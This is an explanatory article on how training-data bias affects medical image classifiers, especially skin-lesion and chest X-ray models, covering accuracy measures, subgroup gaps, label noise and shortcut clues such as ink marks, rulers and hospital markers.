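# Bias in training data for medical image classifiers, and the dataset curation methods tried against it

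## How an image classifier learns, and how unequal accuracy is measured

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and returns a score for one or more diagnoses. It learns its diagnostic rules from a training set, a collection of images that people have already labeled with diagnoses. Its accuracy therefore depends on which patients, cameras and hospitals the images came from, and on how often the labels are correct. Training sets often contain far more images of some patient groups than of others. When a classifier misses more disease in one group than in another, researchers call this bias, but they also use the word for several different causes of the disparity.

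The problem is easy to see in skin-lesion classifiers because their images show skin colour. Their main purpose is to distinguish melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-producing cells and the skin cancer most likely to kill, from the many harmless moles and spots. Many also detect basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, which are much more common than melanoma.

### Training on labelled images

Most of these classifiers have been convolutional neural networks, a design that *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains for radiologists. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. The first layer slides small filters across the grid and records where each one matches a pattern, such as an edge or a dark dot. Later layers combine edges and dots into shapes and textures, and the last layer turns the result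 into a probability for each diagnosis.

The filters consist of adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, which start out random, so the first outputs are useless. *Application of machine learning in ophthalmic imaging modalities* describes how training improves the weights in small steps. The network processes an image and produces its probabilities. A loss function converts the mismatch between those probabilities and the attached diagnosis (the label) into a single number. An optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this number, and the cycle repeats with other images. The usual loss for this kind of task is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, about 1.2 when p is 0.3, and about 4.6 when the network makes a confident mistake and p is 0.01.

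Training reduces the average of this loss over the whole training set, so a group with few images contributes little to what is being reduced. The classifier can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the average, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a sign of disease.

Newer systems often begin from a foundation model, a large network that developers first train on very large and varied image sets and then adapt to particular tasks, as *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of images. Fine-tuning usually still requires labelled images, which may have faults.

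A low loss on the training set proves little, since a large enough network can nearly memorise the set. Developers therefore hold some images back. *Design and Assessment of Convolutional Neural Network Based Methods for Vitiligo Diagnosis* describes the standard arrangement, in which a validation set is used to check progress periodically during training and a test set is used only for the final measurement.

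A classifier's measured accuracy depends on where the test images come from. If developers randomly split one hospital's archive into training and test sets, both sets share the same cameras, photography habits and mix of patients. If the hospital treated almost nobody with dark skin, almost nobody with dark skin will appear in either set. An external test uses images from a hospital, camera or population that supplied no training images. Accuracy often falls on external tests because of distribution shift, the difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is used on.

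### What the picture shows, and where the diagnosis came from

This research uses two types of skin image. A clinical image is an ordinary photograph of the skin. A dermoscopic image is taken through a dermatoscope, a device that magnifies and lights the lesion and reduces surface reflection, making colours and structures in the upper layers of the skin visible. Dermatologists have names for these structures (pigment network, globules, streaks) and spend much of their training learning to read them. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) uses "smartphone image" for any photograph taken on a phone, with or without a clip-on dermoscopic lens, so the term covers both types.

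Clinical images vary more than dermoscopic images because the photographer has little control over the conditions. Bellatreccia, Calegari and colleagues, in *AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis with Non-Dermoscopic Images*, worked with photographs of children's rashes that doctors at a Bologna hospital had taken with consumer cameras. Some were close-ups and some showed the whole body, and poor lighting typically made the skin look darker than it was. Dermoscopic images also vary somewhat, because polarised and non-polarised light bring out different structures in the same lesion.

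Labels also differ in how they are produced. The strongest evidence for a skin cancer is a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Even this label is fallible. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* documents that pathologists disagree fairly often about early melanoma. Doctors cannot reasonably remove every harmless mole just to label it, so many benign lesions are labeled by visual inspection.

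Collections differ in the evidence they require to label a lesion benign. For typical benign lesions with no biopsy or follow-up, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* uses a label only if two experts independently gave the same unequivocal diagnosis. Most contributors to *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* also accepted six months of follow-up without malignant change. *The SLICE-3D dataset*, which contains 400,000 lesion images cropped from whole-body photographs, has the loosest rule. Most of its benign labels are "weak", meaning the lesion had no biopsy and was assumed to be harmless.

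In a collection where every malignant label needs a pathology report, cases that were never biopsied are assumed to be benign. That assumption is probably right nearly every time, but when it is wrong, a cancer is labelled benign. Individual doctors decide whether to biopsy, so if they are slower to suspect cancer in some patients, those patients' labels will be less accurate.

### Sensitivity, specificity, threshold and AUROC

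A classifier outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as disease. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this choice should be based on the medical consequences, not on a statistical optimum. If the score is a trustworthy probability of cancer, a threshold of 10 per cent means accepting up to nine needless interventions for each cancer treated. Researchers often pick the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which treats the two as equally important, though in medicine they almost never are.

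Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Suppose a clinic runs a classifier on 1,000 skin lesions, of which 100 are malignant, and at the chosen threshold its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 cancers and misses 10. It clears 720 of the 900 harmless lesions and raises 180 false alarms, so one in three of the 270 flagged lesions is cancer.

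Overall accuracy is 81 per cent. A program that labelled every lesion harmless would score 90 per cent but detect no cancer, so sensitivity and specificity need to be considered separately.

Lowering the threshold catches some of the 10 missed cancers but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold (Whiting, Sterne and colleagues, 2008, *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*). The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. It summarizes the curve in one number, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

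The clinic's 100 cancers and 900 harmless lesions make 90,000 pairs of one cancer and one harmless lesion. In 64,800 pairs, the classifier flagged the cancer and cleared the harmless lesion, so it certainly ranked the cancer higher. In 1,800, it did the reverse, so it certainly ranked the cancer lower. In the other 23,400, both lesions fell on the same side of the threshold, and the raw scores are needed to determine which ranked higher. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.72 to 0.98. Results at one threshold leave much of the ranking unknown, and an AUROC alone doesn't show how many cancers the classifier would miss in use.

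### How a good average hides a bad subgroup

In the same example, the clinic also applies the same threshold to 100 lesions from a second, smaller group of patients, for whom the sensitivity is only 0.6. The proportion of cancers and the specificity are the same as before.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Malignant | 100 | 10 | 110 |
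| Cancers found | 90 | 6 | 96 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| False alarms | 180 | 18 | 198 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The overall sensitivity of 0.87 hides a large difference between the two groups. Sensitivity is 0.9 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so a patient with cancer in the second group is four times as likely to be missed. The overall figure is an average weighted by each group's share of the cancers, and the second group has only one cancer in eleven. If it had half of them, overall sensitivity would fall to 0.75 and the problem would be easier to notice. The difference between the two groups, 0.3 here, is called the subgroup gap, and researchers can see it only by computing the measure for each group separately. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, warns that a model can likewise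 keep an acceptable overall AUROC while its rate of missed disease differs substantially between groups.

Even separate AUROCs can mislead, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every score by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged but push even very high-risk patients below the threshold. Similarly, if one group's scores all run somewhat low, the classifier may rank that group's lesions well and still miss many of its cancers at the shared threshold. Specificity helps to distinguish this problem from poor ranking. If specificity had risen to 0.95 in the second group as sensitivity fell, a lower threshold for that group might have fixed the problem. In the table it stayed at 0.80, so the ranking is worse at that point, and any threshold that finds 90 per cent of the second group's cancers will also flag more than a fifth of its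 harmless lesions.

Such comparisons can mislead when a group has few cases or when the disease is more common in one group than another. If a classifier finds six of a group's ten cancers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.3 to above 0.8. Groups that are scarce in training sets are usually scarce in test sets as well, so researchers tend to measure the most important gaps least precisely. The share of flagged lesions that are cancers also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 lesions in 1,000 were malignant, a classifier with the original sensitivity and specificity would find 9 cancers and raise 198 false alarms, so about one flagged lesion in 23 would be a cancer instead of one in three. Two groups can therefore differ in this share even if the classifier reads their images equally well.

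Measuring an accuracy gap by skin colour requires a record of skin colour, usually the Fitzpatrick skin type. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the scale in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating psoriasis in white patients. *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* reports that types V and VI, for brown and black skin, were added later. In the version that *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021) reproduces, type I always burns and never tans, type II usually burns and tans minimally, type III occasionally burns and usually tans evenly, type IV rarely burns and always tans well, type V very rarely burns and tans very easily, and type VI never burns and always tans. The scale describes how skin reacts to the sun, but image researchers use it to label how skin looks, a use that many dermatologists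 dispute. Researchers commonly compare types I and II (lighter skin) with types V and VI (darker skin), although some, including Tjiu and Lu, compare types I–III with types IV–VI.

### Three faults called bias

A sensitivity of 0.6 does not indicate its cause. The data may not be at fault, since the disease can be harder to see in one group, and *No Fair Lunch* (2023) cautions that equal predictability across groups is not guaranteed. Where the data are at fault, three faults need to be distinguished, because fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

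The most familiar kind of bias is representation bias, in which the training set has too few examples of a group for the population on which the classifier will be used. If nearly all the melanomas in the training set are on pale skin, the network's filters have few chances to adjust to the same disease on brown skin. This can happen even when every label is correct and every visual sign is genuine. Adding images should help if they show melanoma on dark skin. A thousand images of dark skin without melanoma could balance the number of images from each group, but they wouldn't show the network what the disease looks like on dark skin.

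A shortcut is an image feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training set but has no medical connection to it. Suppose doctors at one clinic draw in ink around the lesions that worry them. Detecting ink then lowers the training loss, and adding more pictures from that clinic increases the network's reliance on it. An internal test doesn't reveal the problem, because the ink still appears with the cancers and the network scores well. Developers do not choose which features the network uses. "We have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction," the researcher Mathias Unberath said in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*.

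Group membership can also become such a clue. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, split the content of an image into the visible effects of disease, x_Z, and the features that reveal the patient's group, x_A. They call a dataset unbiased when p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A), meaning that once the signs of disease are known, the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label y. If cancers are rarer among a dataset's dark-skinned patients, the equation can fail, and dark skin alone will lower the classifier's cancer score. Whether that is an error depends on why the cancers were rarer. Skin cancer is less common in darker skin, but a dataset may also lack such cases because those patients never reached the clinic. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which explanation holds.

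The third fault is label noise, or wrong diagnoses attached to images, that affects one group more than another. It is the hardest of the three to notice because the test set usually has the same wrong labels. If doctors had recorded 3 of the second group's 10 cancers as benign, a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would show a sensitivity of 1.0 on the 7 recorded cancers, but its true sensitivity would be 0.7. Jones and Glocker stress that even a "perfect" model, one with no error on its training set, would reproduce the fault in its data. Collecting more images labelled in the same way would not help.

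How much the wrong labels harm the group depends on how easily the group can be identified from the images. Jones and Glocker write the classifier's task as p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x), where x is the image and the sum runs over the groups a. The term p(a | x) measures how clearly the image shows the patient's group. If the group is clear, the network can learn a separate rule for each group, including a wrong rule for the mislabelled one, without necessarily becoming less accurate for the other. The network learns one blended rule for both groups if the image shows nothing about group membership, and the correct labels then largely outweigh the wrong ones when few images are mislabelled.

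## The first skin-cancer classifiers and the warning about darker skin, 2016 to 2018

Most early programs for classifying skin lesions learned from fewer than a thousand images. For *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) assembled 129,450 images of 2,032 skin diseases. They used all but about 2,000 of them to develop a convolutional network at Stanford University. The images came from Stanford's hospital and 18 clinician-curated online repositories. Nearly all were clinical images, and only 3,374 were dermoscopic.

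The network had already learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of everyday object from 1.28 million photographs, and the Stanford team fine-tuned all its layers on images of skin. They grouped the diseases into 757 training classes, so that no class had too few images to learn from or so many that it dominated the training. They calculated the probability of melanoma by adding up the network's probabilities for the different forms of the disease.

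For the comparison with doctors, Esteva and colleagues used only lesions with a biopsy result. For each image, the dermatologists chose between reassuring the patient and biopsying or treating the lesion.

| Test | Malignant | Benign | Dermatologists | Network's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or harmless keratosis, clinical images | 65 | 70 | 25 | 0.96 |
| Melanoma or mole, clinical images | 33 | 97 | 22 | 0.94 |
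| Melanoma or mole, dermoscopic images | 71 | 40 | 21 | 0.91 |

Most of the dermatologists' results fell below the network's ROC curve, so at the same specificity the network could have found more cancers. On larger test sets of 225 to 1,010 images, the AUROC changed by less than 0.03.

These are averages over all the patients in the test images. Esteva and colleagues did not report the patients' skin types or separate results for darker skin. The clinical-image test had only 33 melanomas, so a group that supplied 6 per cent of them would have had two, far too few to measure sensitivity. Outsiders could not count the skin types in the training set either, because Stanford did not release it. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* calls the results impossible to reproduce, partly for that reason.

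### The ISIC archive and HAM10000

Researchers without a hospital archive needed public images. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), an effort to improve melanoma diagnosis, had begun pooling dermoscopic images from specialist clinics in an open archive. In 2016 it held its first public contest for classifiers. In *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection*, Gutman, Codella and colleagues (2016) reported that the archive held over 10,000 images and argued that broad international participation made it a "representative clinically relevant sample".

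The organisers soon became more cautious. Marchetti, Codella and colleagues (2018), in *Results of the 2016 International Skin Imaging Collaboration*, showed 100 of the contest's test images to eight dermatologists, who on average found 82 per cent of the melanomas with a specificity of 59 per cent. At the same sensitivity, the top-ranked entry had a specificity of 62 per cent and the best combination of entries had 76 per cent. The images came from more than 12 clinics, but Marchetti and colleagues conceded that the images did not sufficiently cover all skin types. Codella, Gutman and colleagues (2017), in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection*, a report on the second contest, also listed uneven representation of ethnicities as a limitation.

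By February 2018 the archive offered 13,786 freely licensed images, all but about 900 of them showing moles or melanomas. Philipp Tschandl, Cliff Rosendahl and Harald Kittler released HAM10000 that year to widen the range of diagnoses. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* documents 10,015 dermoscopic images covering seven categories of pigmented lesion. The Medical University of Vienna supplied 7,756, and Rosendahl took the other 2,259 at his skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The collection, which the three describe as diverse, includes a range of diagnoses and cameras but has no skin-type labels. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, give an estimate of 20 images of lighter skin for each image of darker skin.

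ISIC used HAM10000 as the training set for its 2018 contest and added a small external test. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) compared entries on 1,196 images from the Austrian and Australian institutions and 316 from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. Most entries did worse on the external images. The winner did better, with an average sensitivity across the seven categories of 0.925 on the external images and 0.875 on the others. The paper compared results by hospital, so it did not show how the entries performed on darker skin.

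### Why the archives hold so few images of darker skin

Much of the imbalance comes from the disease itself. The dermatologist Adewole Adamson, in *Health Disparities in Skin Cancer Prevention in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives US melanoma rates of 37 per 100,000 for non-Hispanic white people, 4.9 for Hispanic people and 1 for Black people. Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, but at these rates, a clinic that served equal numbers of Black and white residents and photographed every melanoma would still record about 37 cases in white patients for each case in a Black patient.

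The clinics that built the archives served less mixed populations. Specialist melanoma centres tend to be where melanoma is common, and ISIC's images came mainly from the United States, Europe and Australia. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) lists other public dermoscopic collections, including sets from Portugal, Italy, New York and Buenos Aires.

Referral narrows the group further, because the Vienna department specialises in the early detection of melanoma in high-risk patients, who often have many moles or a family history of the disease. Rosendahl's practice takes patients without a specialist's referral, but it is in an area with a high rate of skin cancer, and its typical patient has severe sun damage. Doctors also select which moles to photograph. In Vienna's follow-up programme they mostly monitored moles that looked atypical, plus a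 few ordinary ones chosen at random. A patient whom nobody considers at risk is unlikely to enter such a programme, so is unlikely to supply even pictures of harmless moles.

Some exclusions probably affect darker skin more. According to Adamson, most melanomas in darker skin types are acral, growing on the palms, the soles or around the nails. HAM10000 excludes lesions under the nails, on the eyes and on mucous membranes. Adamson also writes that the Stanford study excluded acral lesions. That may be true of its tests, but it can't be true of its training set, because Esteva and colleagues name an acral melanoma among their training classes.

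Melanoma is rare in Black patients, but those who have it are about 2.5 times as likely as white patients with melanoma to have stage IV disease, the most advanced stage, at diagnosis, according to Adamson's figures. Earlier detection could therefore help them a great deal.

### The warning of 2018

In a short opinion article, *Machine Learning and Health Care Disparities in Dermatology* (2018), Adamson and Avery Smith, a software engineer in Baltimore, warned that however advanced the algorithm, "it may underperform on images of lesions in skin of color" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *AI could exacerbate racial disparities in dermatology, researchers say*). They pointed to the origins of the ISIC images and, as MobiHealthNews reported, to the fact that melanomas "can look different on dark skin". They thought the technology might benefit only fair-skinned people.

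Adamson and Smith's warning about darker skin was a prediction, without measurements to support it. The first published test of these classifiers on biopsy-proven lesions in darker skin came several years later. The prediction could have been wrong if melanoma looked similar enough on all skin. They still wanted developers to act early. They asked archives to add images of darker skin and called for software that could detect melanoma across skin types or, failing that, for separate algorithms.

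In December 2018, Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues argued in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* that historical data across medicine reflect unequal care as well as disease, so a model that learns from them may perpetuate the inequality.

### How an average loss can favour the majority

If developers sort the training images into two groups, they can write the average loss that training minimises as

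L = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the groups' shares of the training images, and L₁ and L₂ are the average losses within each group. Suppose that 94 per cent of the images show lighter skin and 6 per cent show darker skin, which is slightly more balanced than the estimate for HAM10000.

If an adjustment to the network lowers the loss for lighter skin by one point and raises it for darker skin by x points, the average loss changes by −0.94 + 0.06x. The average still falls as long as x is below 0.94/0.06, or about 15.7, so a small improvement for the larger group can outweigh a much bigger decline in performance for the smaller one.

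Suppose 94% of the training images show lighter skin, and the model starts with a loss of 0.30 on both lighter and darker skin. An adjustment that changes the loss to 0.29 on lighter skin and 0.40 on darker skin lowers the average to 0.2966, so training favours it. If each group had supplied half the images, the same adjustment would have raised the average to 0.345.

This does harm only when the two groups need different rules. If melanoma has the same signs on all skin, a rule that works for lighter skin also works for darker skin. With 9,400 images of lighter skin and 600 of darker skin, the network then estimates one rule from 10,000 examples. The errors in that estimate are random, and more images from either group will reduce them.

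Having few examples still matters for anything the network can learn only from darker skin, such as how healthy brown skin looks under a dermatoscope. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images, so an estimate from 600 images is about four times as noisy as one from 9,400, but it isn't systematically pulled towards the majority.

The pull appears when the disease looks different in each group. Redness is a well-known case: Armitage (2022), in *Training physicians and algorithms in dermatology diversity*, quotes the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou on how differently it appears on dark and light skin. Imagine a very simple classifier with a single cut-off, t, for how red a patch must look before it counts as inflamed. The best cut-off is 10 for lighter skin and 4 for darker skin, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best value. Training then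 minimises

0.94(t − 10)² + 0.06(t − 4)²

The loss is lowest when the cut-off is the weighted average of the two ideal values, t = 0.94 × 10 + 0.06 × 4 = 9.64. That is 0.36 from the ideal for lighter skin and 5.64 from the ideal for darker skin. After squaring, the extra loss is about 245 times as large for darker skin. Collecting ten times as many images in the same proportions would leave the cut-off at 9.64.

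A real network can learn a separate rule for darker skin if the images show skin colour clearly, but it must learn it from the darker-skin images. At a ratio of 20 to 1, HAM10000 would contain about 480 of these. If melanoma were equally common in both groups' images, about 53 of the 1,113 melanoma images would show darker skin, and the incidence figures suggest the real number is lower. A rule learned from so few cancers would be very noisy.

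Morales-Forero and colleagues argue that a collection can include patients in their true proportions and still produce unequal accuracy, as one would expect from the averaged loss. They note that the 20:1 ratio is close to the difference in melanoma incidence between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, so HAM10000 may well reflect its source population.

### How a shared threshold adds a gap

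A gap can also arise when the signs of disease are identical on all skin and the network has learned them perfectly. Suppose cancers make up 10 per cent of the training lesions on lighter skin but only 2 per cent of those on darker skin. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a lesion is cancer are the background odds (1 to 9 on lighter skin, 1 to 49 on darker skin) multiplied by how many times more often its signs occur in cancers than in harmless lesions. Lesions with the same signs therefore get lower scores on darker skin.

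| Visible signs | Share of cancers | Share of harmless lesions | Score on lighter skin | Score on darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 3% | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Moderate | 30% | 6% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 10% | 91% | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

With a shared threshold of 0.2, the classifier flags strong and moderate signs on lighter skin but only strong signs on darker skin. Sensitivity is 0.90 for lighter skin and 0.60 for darker skin, and specificity is 0.91 and 0.97 respectively. The AUROC is the same in both groups.

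A threshold of 0.05 for darker skin would give the classifier a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.91, the same as for lighter skin, but it would also produce more false alarms. If cancer rates in the clinic match those in the training set, about one in six flagged lesions on darker skin would be cancer, compared with about half on lighter skin. If cancers on darker skin are more common in the clinic than in the training set, the original scores were too low, which strengthens the case for a lower threshold. To choose that threshold, developers would need biopsied lesions from patients of known skin type, and HAM10000 does not record skin type.

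## Rulers, ink marks and hospital labels as misleading clues, from 2018

A classifier can also fail because it relies on shortcuts, such as ink marks, rulers or the lettering on X-rays, instead of signs of disease. In 2018 researchers began to measure how much these clues inflate test results, first in chest X-rays and then in skin images.

### How a network comes to rely on a shortcut

Suppose a training set contains 100 melanomas and 900 harmless moles, and doctors drew ink marks beside 60 of the melanomas and 45 of the moles. A network that has learned only the overall cancer rate gives every image a probability of 0.10, and its average loss is 0.33. If it learns to detect only ink, it can give inked lesions a probability of 0.57 and all others 0.04. This lowers the average loss to 0.24, so training favours detecting ink.

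Ink is also easier to detect than melanoma. The first layer's filters can detect a violet line by its colour alone, while detecting an irregular pigment network takes several layers. The classifier therefore tends to learn about ink early, which slows its later learning. With the usual loss, each image's correction to the classifier's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. At first, the correction is 0.90 for every melanoma. Once the classifier detects ink, the correction falls to 0.43 for inked melanomas, so 60 of the 100 melanomas contribute less than half as much to learning what melanoma looks like.

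In a test set split at random from the same images, about 60 per cent of the melanomas and 5 per cent of the moles also have ink beside them, so a classifier that only detects ink would have an AUROC of about 0.78. That classifier would do no better than chance at a clinic that never uses ink.

### Hospitals as clues

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's network for an external test. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2 per cent of NIH's and 1.0 per cent of Indiana's. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which doctors use for patients too ill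 to go to the radiology department. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted reports as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was also lower within each training hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined figure is higher because, when the two hospitals' images are pooled, about three-quarters of the pairs of one diseased and one healthy image come from different hospitals, and the network can rank most of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

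A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It made heavy use of the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but it didn't need them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent but with the cases split differently between the two hospitals, and trained a network on each group.

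| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the internal and external results agreed. When the rates were unequal, the internal results improved but the Indiana results got worse. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a clue. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction.

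The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates differed, at 41.1 per cent on the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department.

A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers often took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and all their other X-rays from another, so the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks on data assembled this way. Their department at the University of Washington, the Allen School (2021), reported that accuracy stayed high on held-back images from the same dataset but fell by half on external ones. Maps of the most influential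 pixels highlighted text markers and image corners, sometimes instead of the lungs. Networks trained on a second dataset, drawn from a single region, showed a similar drop.

Janizek said that the techniques for weakening such associations fail when the association is perfect, meaning that no training image contradicts the rule "this source means COVID-19". Ben Ahmed, Hall and colleagues examined the same hazard in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), using 655 X-rays of COVID-19 and 1,069 pre-COVID X-rays of other pneumonias.

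Large public collections still carry traces of their origin. For *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 frontal chest X-rays from each of four collections, three American and one Spanish. They converted the images to the same size and file format, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners, where lettering usually appears. Their best network still identified the collection with an F1 score of 99.3 out of 100, where guessing would give about 25. (F1 penalises both missed and false identifications.) The score was 99.0 when only the heart and lungs were visible and 88.6 when only organ outlines were. Shuffling the pixels, which destroys every shape, lowered it to 62.5.

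So the usual clean-up doesn't remove the clue, which seems to lie mostly in brightness and texture. But Dack and Dai didn't train a network to diagnose anything, so their result doesn't show that disease classifiers use the clue. In the 2018 experiment, the clue would have done little to help the networks predict pneumonia when both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate. Dack and Dai's network may also have detected some real differences between patients. For example, the lungs fill more of the frame in the Spanish images, which could come from either the patients' bodies or the framing. Dack and Dai also did not match the collections for disease.

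### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Treatment can also leave a clue in the image. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. X-rays taken afterwards may still have the label "pneumothorax", so a network can learn to detect the tube rather than the collapsed lung.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) had no drain, then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set and found drains in 80 per cent of them. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis,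 since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal and a patient with a drain is already receiving care.

That comparison doesn't fully isolate the drain's effect, because treated and untreated lungs may look different in other ways. Olesen, Weng and colleagues found stronger evidence in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024). In CheXpert, a Stanford collection, their networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even when the patient had no collapsed lung. They also found drains in fewer than half of the NIH pneumothorax images they examined, so the 80 per cent figure is uncertain. Partly because treated cases still complicate research, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on a different collection, in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

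### Ink, rulers and blanked-out lesions

The effect of ink on skin classifiers is easier to isolate, because a doctor can photograph a lesion, mark the skin and photograph it again. Winkler, Fink and colleagues did this for 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They ran the images through a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Ink reduced its specificity from 84.1 to 45.8 per cent, raising the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. The classifier flagged 22 of the melanomas without ink and all 23 with it.

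The AUROC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. It would probably fall further in a clinic that marks only some lesions, because an inked mole could then score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink had appeared more often beside melanomas in the training set, but the images are proprietary. An experiment in *Skin Deep Unlearning* supports their explanation. It removed the inked harmless lesions from a set of ISIC images and duplicated the inked melanomas, and a classifier trained on the altered set had a similar weakness. The paper also cites later work by Winkler's group that found a comparable effect from rulers, which dermatologists place beside lesions to show their size.

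In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues trained and tested networks on 2,594 dermoscopic images from ISIC, hiding the lesion and covering more of each image at every step. They also tested the ISIC-trained networks on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection.

| What the network received | AUROC on ISIC | AUROC on the Atlas |
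|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline still visible | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Black box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

Completely black images gave 0.50, as expected. Bissoto and colleagues point out that 0.71 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved, but the comparison is weak because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images.

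The networks had also trained on the blanked-out images, so the experiment shows that the surroundings contain clues to the diagnosis, but not how much an ordinary network uses them when it can see the lesion. Some of these clues may be legitimate, such as sun damage in the nearby skin. The largest lesions needed a bigger box, so the images still contained a little information about lesion size.

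In a second experiment, the researchers gave networks maps of the structures that dermatologists look for, such as pigment network and streaks. Adding a map to the whole image didn't improve accuracy, and networks that received only the maps did worse than networks that received only the surrounding skin.

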